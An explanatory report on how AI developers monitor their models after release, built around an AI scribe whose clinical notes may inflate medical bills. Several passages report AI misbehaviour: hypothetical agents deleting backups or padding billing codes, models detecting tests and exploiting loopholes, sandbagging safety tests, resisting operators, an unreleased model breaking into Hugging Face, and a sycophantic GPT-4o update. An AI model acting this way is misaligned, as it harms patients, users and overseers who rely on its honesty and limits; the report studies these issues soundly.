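# Do AI companies watch for the harms their own models cause?

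## What a developer can see once its model is in use

Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how people use an AI model after its release, how it behaves and what effects it has. Developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), have some means of doing this. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But much of the use takes place inside other organisations' products. A deployer is an organisation that builds a model into a product or uses it in its own work, such as a medical software firm or a hospital. A developer's knowledge of its model's effects depends heavily on what deployers, and the companies in between, pass on.

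Post-deployment monitoring is a new subject. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of how much developers disclose about their models, includes seven indicators on it, in a category that earlier editions lacked. Medical billing is hard to monitor because a developer may never see a bill, even when its model wrote the clinical note that the bill is based on.

### From the clinic to the bill

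Suppose a patient visits a clinic about a knee that has hurt for a month, and the doctor uses an AI scribe, software that listens to the visit and drafts the clinical note. Some of these products run on frontier models. In introducing its healthcare products, OpenAI (2026) named Abridge and Ambience among the companies building tools such as automated clinical documentation on its API, which lets other companies' software call its models. The clinic knows more about the visit than the scribe company or the model's developer will. It has the patient's history, and its doctor knows which examinations took place and which were only discussed.

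The recording goes to the medical software firm. Its system turns the speech into text and adds written instructions about which sections the note needs, how long it should be, and what to do with a diagnosis the doctor mentioned in passing. Together, the text and instructions make up the prompt. The firm holds the transcript, the instructions and the draft that comes back, and it knows which clinic made the request. If doctors correct their notes inside its product, it can also see what they changed.

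Next the prompt goes to the host, the company that runs the model on its computers. The host may be the developer or a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. Under US health department guidance quoted by the law firm Mintz (2016), a cloud company that handles patient data for a clinic, directly or as a subcontractor, is a "business associate". US health privacy law requires it to have a business associate agreement, a contract that must be in place before a supplier handles identifiable patient information for a healthcare provider or insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one. With the contract in place, the developer may lawfully receive patient information. How much of it the developer keeps depends on its terms and on the route by which the software firm bought the model.

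If the firm calls OpenAI directly, OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain the prompts, the responses and the results of safety classifiers, which are automated systems that label text as possibly harmful. When OpenAI's transcription service processes the audio of a visit, OpenAI stores neither the audio nor the text. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores no conversation content by default, but it requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and may keep a flagged session for up to two years. Anthropic tells health customers that they can use those models under a business associate agreement, but the 30-day storage requirement still applies. Some customers of either company obtain zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them.

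When customers use the same model through a cloud provider, the developer usually cannot read their prompts or the model's outputs. Microsoft does not make its Azure customers' prompts and outputs available to OpenAI, and Microsoft's own staff carry out any human review. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, AWS gives those developers no access to logs, prompts or completions. AWS may itself keep text to detect abuse. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it can store flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. When Claude Fable 5 launched, AWS required customers to accept a setting that let it share their data with Anthropic. That changed within a few months, and under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now does the required review itself and shares nothing.

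The data processor can differ between models sold through the same cloud. Anthropic is the data processor for a firm that buys Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, while Microsoft is the data processor for a firm that buys OpenAI's models there.

A developer that keeps the text may still not know whose it is, because its customer is the software firm, which can send notes from many clinics through one account. Anthropic lets a firm register its own customers so that each request is labeled with the customer it is for.

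The draft goes back to the doctor, who reads it, perhaps corrects it, and signs it. The note then enters the patient's record. The clinic, or a billing company working for it, picks the codes that determine the payment and sends a claim to the insurer. The developer sees the draft but does not learn whether the doctor struck out a sentence, which codes the clinic chose, or whether the insurer paid. The insurer can compare claims from thousands of doctors, but the claims do not include the prompt behind each note. The clinic comes closest to seeing the whole process, but it also gains from a larger bill.

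### Three kinds of harm

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm. For example, a swindler might have a model write an email in the style of the victim's bank. Model misconduct is a harmful or forbidden action that the model takes without anyone asking for it. An agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that was told to tidy a folder might also delete the backups. Harm from ordinary use occurs when people use the model as intended and the model breaks no rules. A recruiter who screens job applications with a model may unintentionally reject applicants because of their names. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists that case among the risks that governments and the public see very little of.

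The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Its malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control over a system. For monitoring, it helps to separate the two because they leave different traces. An agent's forbidden act may stand out in the record of its actions, while a slightly wrong summary looks like any other summary.

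An inflated medical bill can come about in any of these ways. A clinic owner may instruct the software to describe every visit as complicated, which is misuse. An agent with access to the billing system may add a code to reach a revenue target. Or an AI scribe may write fuller notes than a tired doctor would, and the person who picks the codes may read them as describing harder visits. In that last case, nobody need have intended to raise the bill, and the higher bill may be correct if the doctor used to leave out work that was done. Whether it is correct depends on what happened during the visit.

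### Where a developer can check

Developers start checking a model before release. In a pre-deployment evaluation, they give the model prepared tasks or ask testers to provoke it into doing harm, and study the results. These tests suit dangers that developers can name in advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon.

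A safety classifier can check each request as it happens. It scans the prompt, the response or both, and the system may then block the answer. On Azure, Microsoft evaluates prompts and completions in real time and filters content that crosses a set threshold. This kind of check can work without stored text, so it can continue where a customer has opted out of storage. But it covers only the text being checked, so a classifier that scans the note about the knee can't detect that the same clinic's notes have grown steadily longer since spring.

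Stored logs make that comparison possible. An analyst, or more often another model, can search many exchanges and accounts for a pattern that can't be seen in any single exchange. The search can go back only as far as the storage period and covers only customers whose text the developer keeps.

A developer's remaining opportunity to spot harm comes when somebody complains. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, would have them follow user reports, news and public incident databases, and set thresholds that trigger an automatic alert to a human operator. An investigator then has to reconstruct events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls for monitoring data complete enough that an outsider could retrace, step by step, what went into the system, what came out and what state it was in before things went wrong. It also calls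 for evidence that lets investigators later work out how far the harm spread, how often it occurred and how severe it was. For the knee patient, investigators would have to trace the recording, the prompt, the draft, the doctor's corrections and the claim, and several companies would have to share their records. If an insurer questioned the bill a year after the visit, a developer that deletes text after 30 days would no longer have it.

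Developers would still need to check their models after release even if the tests before release improved. Stein and colleagues argue that risks ultimately arise from real use, as a system interacts with people and institutions, and that connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways nobody predicted. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that real tasks often have vague aims and results that are hard to measure. They also say that most assessments study a model in isolation and that few involve a representative number of human participants. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

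The medical note is an ordinary example of this gap. A developer could and should test whether drafts match transcripts, but the software firm may rewrite its instructions long after the model's release. The test also doesn't cover whether doctors read the drafts before signing them or how the clinic chooses billing codes. A sentence that overstates the care given may do no harm at a clinic where the doctor deletes it, but raise the bill at another.

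### What information exists, and who has it

Stein and colleagues sort the information available for monitoring into three types. Model integration and usage information covers which application companies build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they use it. Application usage information covers what happens inside a product, such as the purpose of a request, the tools the model can reach or the text of the exchange. Impact and incident information covers effects on people and society, including accidents and near misses. In the clinic's case, the first type would include the fact that a scribe company runs on a certain model, the second would include the prompts and drafts for the doctors' notes, and the third would include the change in what patients and insurers pay.

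Hosts usually hold the data on integration, and application companies usually hold the data on usage. Impacts mostly come to light through outside observation, in incident reports, surveys of the people affected and economic statistics. Ziosi and colleagues use the same three categories and find gaps in all of them. Data on integration are limited, and researchers often piece them together from surveys and voluntary reports, though Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised statistics. Companies collect usage data inconsistently and seldom to a common standard. The public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and are incompatible with one another.

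A developer that sells directly to a software firm normally knows a fair amount about how its model is integrated, since it knows the customer and the volume of requests. It has some of the usage data, namely prompts and drafts for a limited time, but not the corrections. It knows almost nothing about the impacts unless someone writes in or a newspaper reports them. If it sells through a cloud provider, it loses most of the usage data. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing at all. A developer sees the most when it also hosts the model and provides the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can then see the conversations, but not what users do afterwards.

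The gap matters because the types of information are most useful when combined. Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which links a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations, and can then change a warning label or withdraw the drug. A comparable check on medical notes would require comparing the drafts with the claims, but different companies usually hold the two.

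People draw four different conclusions from this arrangement. Some hold that developers already watch for what matters most, the rare misuse or misconduct that could do catastrophic damage. Critics answer that this focus overlooks ordinary harm, which may affect far more people. Others put confidentiality first and say developers should not see customers' data, especially patients' data, even if that makes monitoring somewhat less effective. A fourth group, including Stein and colleagues, wants outsiders to check, led by governments, because companies have limited incentives to share what they know.

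## The case that developers already watch for the harms that matter most

People send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than any team of reviewers could read, so a developer has to choose what to look for. Defenders of the current choice say developers should look first for harm that can't be undone. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, whereas an insurer that has overpaid a clinic can demand its money back.

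The defence also argues that developers are well placed to detect plans for a biological weapon but badly placed to detect fraud, which others already look for. Fraud was a crime long before language models existed, and insurers employ auditors to find it while prosecutors take some of the cases to court. Both work from claims, which stay on file for years and which the developer never sees. Someone planning to build a biological weapon may leave few records anywhere before using it, and a conversation with a model could be one of them.

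In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave low marks to the safety policies of twelve companies, but they accept part of this case. They point out that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that a company can't rely on learning this way where a single accident could be irreversible or global.

The argument about auditors is weaker. An auditor who doubts a claim will usually check the clinical note. If a model wrote a fuller note than the visit justified, the note will support the claim, and the auditor may need the transcript or the prompt to see that the note overstates the visit.

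### From a flag to a banned account

A swindler might ask a model for an email in the style of the victim's bank. A safety classifier estimates how likely it is that the exchange breaks a rule, and the system flags the exchange if the score is above a threshold set by the company. Any threshold leads to some mistakes, and a lower one catches more swindlers but also flags more bank employees drafting real notices. OpenAI uses classifiers, fixed rules, and other manual and automated analysis, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

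The next step is review, and the first reviewer may be another model. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 for moderation decisions a few model generations ago, partly to reduce the amount of abusive material human moderators had to see. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised employees may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. A reviewer can look beyond the one email and check, for instance, whether the account has asked for hundreds like it or whether other accounts use the same wording.

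If the reviewer confirms the abuse, the company acts on the account. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation, and looks for systematic or coordinated abuse. A company may also tell the authorities, and may publish what it found so that other companies can protect themselves. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that state-backed groups had abused OpenAI's models.

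An investigation can also start with a person's report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, lists ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees who raise a concern, support tickets, regulators, the press, and activity outside its own services. Staff then judge how severe the incident is and look for its cause and extent. A patient or an insurer who suspected that a model was inflating bills could report it through one of these channels, though only after the bills had gone out.

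In August 2026 OpenAI announced a kind of monitoring that uses more computing, for its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that read activations, the numbers inside the network as the model works. They sample every token (a word or piece of a word), should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and add about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its stronger models, and whenever its Astra model uses tools. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models. Devoting this much computing to monitoring supports the claim that the company takes the dangers it ranks highest seriously.

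Researchers who study these safeguards tend to focus on the same dangers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from GovAI, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from people who don't work for a state. It treats monitoring as one of five safeguards, along with filtering the training data, further training to make the model safer, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. But the same tools can serve other purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies building on a developer's model could also run classifiers and monitor their own users. A medical software firm could do so for its clinics.

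### Clio, a search for what nobody expected

A classifier finds the kinds of harm its makers had in mind, but Anthropic built Clio to reveal patterns nobody had thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Anthropic's model, Claude, reads conversations and human analysts see only summaries of large groups of them.

Clio starts by extracting "facets", which are single attributes of a conversation. Software can count some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the topic or the user's task, a model reads the conversation and writes a short answer. For the visit about the knee, the answer might be "draft a clinic note about joint pain".

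Each answer then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers calculated to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into a chosen number of groups, k. It places k centres among the lists, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Because the grouping is based on meaning, two requests for the same thing can end up together even if they share hardly any words, a connection that a simple search for matching text would miss.

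A model reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and summary for the group. Clio arranges the groups in levels, from a few dozen broad headings, such as writing assistance, down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts explore the groups on a map and can colour them by language, growth, or how often Claude refused a request.

A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost less than $500 at the same rate. This weakens the argument from scarcity because, although human reviewers remain few, a developer can afford a first automated check for far more than the catastrophic risks.

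Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The instructions for the first summary tell the model to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The instructions for the group summaries exclude private information again.
4. A model reads the finished summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Clio's definition of private information includes anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 people. Many clinics are that small, so an ordinary Clio run would hide a single clinic's unusual habits by design. The team found it hard to apply mathematical guarantees of privacy to free text, so they relied on tests instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Clio produced no groups containing private data.

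To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, on topics chosen in advance. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. The team warns that the model may misread slang or sarcasm, that unusual topics may land in the wrong group, and that a broad label may hide an important subtopic.

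The team then ran Clio on a million conversations chosen at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, puts education at more than 7% and business strategy and operations at nearly 6%. Smaller groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints and disaster preparedness. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. These findings aren't about harm, but a developer can hardly notice changes in how people use its model if it doesn't know what ordinary use looks like.

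#### What Clio found when Anthropic used it for safety

Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check for safety work, and a few authorised employees can then trace a group back to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude.

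Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. In the months before that year's US elections, it examined conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it removed broke its rules against general campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

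Clio could also check the classifiers. A model scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how worrying it seemed. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation of 0.71 was fairly strong, but it left about half of the variation between groups unexplained, and the disagreements were informative.

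The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on their own résumés, perhaps because a résumé is full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests they missed. The comparison also assumes the scoring model was right, though the team reports that it tested the scores and found them reliable.

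These errors partly support the case for narrow monitoring. If classifiers mistake a job application for stalking, a classifier for exaggerated medical notes would probably flag many honest doctors' notes. But the same work shows that a developer can find such errors with little effort and correct them.

#### What Clio left out

The published Clio results cover individual users of Claude.ai. They exclude business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through the API, so they would not cover a medical software firm. Anthropic also ran Clio on some of the API traffic it handled directly for safety investigations, and kept those results internal. Those runs excluded some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

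Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't track what happens outside a conversation. It could group a thousand clinic notes without any sign of what the clinics charged. It also can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent. Because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

That last limit fits poorly with the view that developers should concentrate on rare catastrophes. Clio would miss a case like a lone user seeking help with a weapon. It is better suited to detecting a gradual change in how thousands of clinics ask for their notes, provided the developer holds the notes and somebody thinks to examine them over time.

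Anthropic no longer relies on conversations alone to learn about the effects of its models. It has surveyed 81,000 Claude users and linked their economic concerns to its measurements of Claude's traffic. A survey can reveal effects that never appear in a prompt. But a survey of users would mostly miss the patients and insurers who may be affected when a clinic uses the model to draft its notes.

### What OpenAI's threat reports describe

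OpenAI has published reports on abuse of its models since early 2024. Three from late summer and autumn 2026 show the kinds of cases it publishes.

The first, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes one cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Investigators traced AI-generated social media posts to a much larger operation, which included a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

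OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes a campaign in which OpenAI itself was the victim. The operators manipulated its models into revealing their protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which others could use to train a rival model. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on October 8 and covers two clusters of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators used an invented woman named Mia Clark to run a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they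 were working for. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, and shared information on both operations with the authorities.

OpenAI learned about the Russian operation from reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write for a superior, describing what they had done elsewhere. They mostly didn't use it to write propaganda. So a developer can sometimes learn of harm far outside its own service if users write about it there. A clinic owner who asked a chatbot for a memo on raising revenue by exaggerating visits would leave a similar trace, but an AI scribe that merely writes long notes wouldn't.

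Two of these reports concern political influence and one concerns the theft of OpenAI's own work. None of the four campaigns they describe involved medical billing. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI can uncover organised deception by people hiding their identity and location. But they describe only what the company caught and chose to publish, so they don't show how much it missed.

The emphasis on influence operations also follows from OpenAI's view, argued in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that manipulation of public opinion is often better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluating the model beforehand. The same argument could apply to billing, where the harm depends on what a clinic does with the text.

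### How bad is "severe"?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company prepares for the most dangerous abilities its models might acquire. It defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its main focus is on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up the development of AI.

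An ability joins that list only if the risk it creates meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must reach the severe level. The outcome must be one that nobody could have brought about with the tools of 2021. Finally, the damage must be immediate or impossible to repair.

Inflated medical bills don't meet the framework's tests for size and permanence. If AI scribes added an unjustified $20 to each of 500 million visits a year, the total would be $10 billion. That is an enormous sum for patients and insurers, but only a twentieth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Insurers could also recover some of the money. It is less clear whether the harm is new. Clinics exaggerated bills before 2021, but the framework also counts an outcome as new if people could not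 previously achieve it at that scale or for that cost.

Many other serious harms also fall below the line. A fraud that empties a hundred bank accounts falls far below it, and so does a faulty hiring tool that turns away thousands of qualified applicants, unless the economic damage is extraordinary.

OpenAI has since adopted a lower bar alongside this one. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The imagined $10 billion is ten times that amount, but it would come from millions of separate claims at thousands of clinics, which is hard to call a single incident. An agent that padded claims without being told to might be closer to what the framework covers, because its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it.

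The older definition is still in use. When OpenAI published the new document, it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which Constantin dates to December 2023. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nevertheless used the framework to give a model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, and referred readers to the April 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices. In November, OpenAI was still rating models on the old scale.

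OpenAI also acts on some harms below the bar. In a footnote to the definition, it says that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set the bar high so the gravest risks would get proportionate attention. The influence campaign with small audiences came nowhere near causing thousands of deaths, yet OpenAI investigated it and banned the accounts. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting images and other material that show child sexual abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It has also begun, rather late, to look for signs of psychological distress among its users.

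So the bar determines which abilities can delay or stop a release, and a harm that falls below it can still receive attention. The footnote doesn't name these lesser harms. An outsider can work out from the framework when OpenAI would hold back a model that helps people make weapons, but not whether the company checks how its models affect medical bills.

### Dangers that are not on the list

One objection to a short list of known dangers is that the next disaster may not be on it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

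The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are at least partly due to companies not adopting practices that others already use. The six best-known companies scored as follows.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
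| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |

Risk identification covers how a company classifies known dangers, searches for unknown ones and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk treatment covers protections, such as security and safeguards against misuse, and monitoring after release. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on searching for unknown dangers. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, might turn up new risks, and Nvidia mentioned tests for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already named. None scored above 10% on using its red teams' discoveries to update its understanding of the risks.

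Meta and xAI did comparatively well at describing how a danger could unfold. Meta publishes scenarios that trace how a model's ability could lead to a catastrophe, for example an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. It also makes more detailed commitments to monitoring after release than Google DeepMind does. xAI publishes threat scenarios too, but it had the lowest mark for risk treatment. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results.

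One answer to the objection is that the lists change, as the developers' documents show. OpenAI reviews its tracked areas periodically, or when it learns something significant, and keeps a second list of abilities that need more research, such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and expanded its treatment of models that might resist their operators. OpenAI's 2026 governance document also includes manipulation, which was not among its three tracked areas a year earlier. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a workstream for "unknown unknowns".

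Companies may also do more than they promise in their frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues admit. They scored only the frameworks and gave no credit for research papers, since a company may have abandoned the experiment a paper describes. This leaves out work such as Clio, which Anthropic built to find unexpected uses and harms, yet the company received almost no credit for searching for unknown dangers. The scores also cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

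This is a reasonable defence of what the companies do, but the public has to take much of it on trust. A company can quietly stop a practice that it never promised to continue. xAI's case shows that a company may not keep a written promise either.

Most of the changes to the lists have also added large, dramatic dangers like those already there, such as manipulation of elections and models that resist control. OpenAI's five conditions would admit another danger of that sort if someone noticed it in time, but they would exclude a harm made of many small, repairable losses, however well the company understood it. For ordinary harm, then, failing to foresee a risk is only part of the problem. Even if OpenAI foresaw inflated billing, its framework would not require anyone to look for it.

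A company can miss a danger it already tracks if it misjudges which model poses it. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity as a risk area for more than a year when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

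## The case that developers overlook the harms of ordinary use

Critics of AI developers' priorities argue that companies search their own records for attackers and early signs of catastrophe, but learn about harm from ordinary use only when a user complains, a reporter calls or a family sues.

Someone trained to look for abuse can easily miss this kind of harm. The user has no false identity or network of accounts, and may even like the product. A company can receive dozens of such cases without connecting them, because each looks like one person's misfortune.

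The evidence comes mainly from a count of companies' published research and from events at OpenAI in 2025, when some ChatGPT users lost touch with reality.

### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They took most of the papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

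To find the research on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "oversight", which removed about half the papers. An OpenAI model then checked the rest, leaving 1,178. A model also sorted these into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. A growing share of the companies' papers fell under alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and under testing and evaluation. Both subjects mostly concern models before release. Two AI models sorted the testing papers further and classified only about 15 to 35% as dealing in substance with systems in real use, though they left many papers unsorted.

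The team also ran a keyword search of all the generative AI papers, including those that weren't about safety, for eight sensitive subjects. These included medicine, finance, misinformation, factual errors, and the power of models to persuade or flatter. Only 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) touched on any of the eight. For these counts, the team credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

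The companies had nine papers on medicine and nine on finance, while the universities had 53 on medicine and 36 on finance. The companies had six papers on persuasion, flattery and related behaviour, and neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which developers routinely use to police their products.

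These numbers support the critics less strongly than they first appear to. The universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the eight subjects, and they have no product to protect, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Outside researchers also lack the data, as Strauss and colleagues point out. The companies wrote 24 papers on factual and coding errors and the universities wrote 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. The search was also crude. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could have missed a paper about AI scribes and doctors' notes.

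A bigger difficulty is that counting published papers doesn't measure internal monitoring. A company may monitor a problem for years without publishing a paper about it. The count also leaves out the system cards in which developers report tests of a new model. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to what users experience. They argue that companies hold detailed records of how their systems behave and have legal and competitive reasons to keep them private. If they are right, we would expect few papers from a company whether or not it monitors for these harms.

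Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study in *IEEE Access*, but it used the same papers, so it can't reflect anything that companies began after March 2025. The count is good evidence that the public knows little about how models affect medicine and finance, but it doesn't show what a company was searching for inside its own records. Learning that requires asking the people who worked there.

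### ChatGPT and users in distress

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had at least once looked closely at how another company's product was affecting the people who used it. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was using OpenAI's technology. Some of its users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her colleagues disagreed about whether to interfere with what adults chose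 to do. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

OpenAI first studied its own users' emotional attachment after it gave ChatGPT a more human voice in 2024. Testers had begun thanking the chatbot more often, and when the testing ended they told it they would miss it. That autumn, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, published on March 21, 2025, reported that the voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But this may only be because lonely or unhappy people turn to a chatbot more.

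OpenAI began this study before any public scandal, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim. But the study was a research project, and the company wasn't yet routinely searching for users in trouble.

That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of odd emails about conversations with ChatGPT. The senders said it had understood them as nobody ever had and revealed mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that they had made the company aware of the new behaviour.

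#### The April update

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT users got by default. It tried several candidates on different groups of users, and one, known internally as HH, did best. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH seemed off because it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25.

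Users immediately complained about the flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It restored a version from late March as the default for hundreds of millions of people, even though Altman had posted that the last couple of updates, including the March version, were too sycophantic.

When OpenAI's teams looked for the cause, they found that their training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The same bias had affected their judgment of the finished model. User ratings and return visits are a form of post-deployment monitoring, and in this case they made a harmful trait look like an improvement. A dedicated test for sycophancy might have caught the problem. OpenAI was still developing one, although a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

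#### What the investigators were looking for

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had a team that searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, material that exploits children. The team was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

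This is the most direct evidence for the critics' view, because it concerns what a developer did internally rather than what it published. It covers only one company during one period, and part of it rests on anonymous accounts. But it matches OpenAI's threat reports from that period, which describe hidden operators and organised deception.

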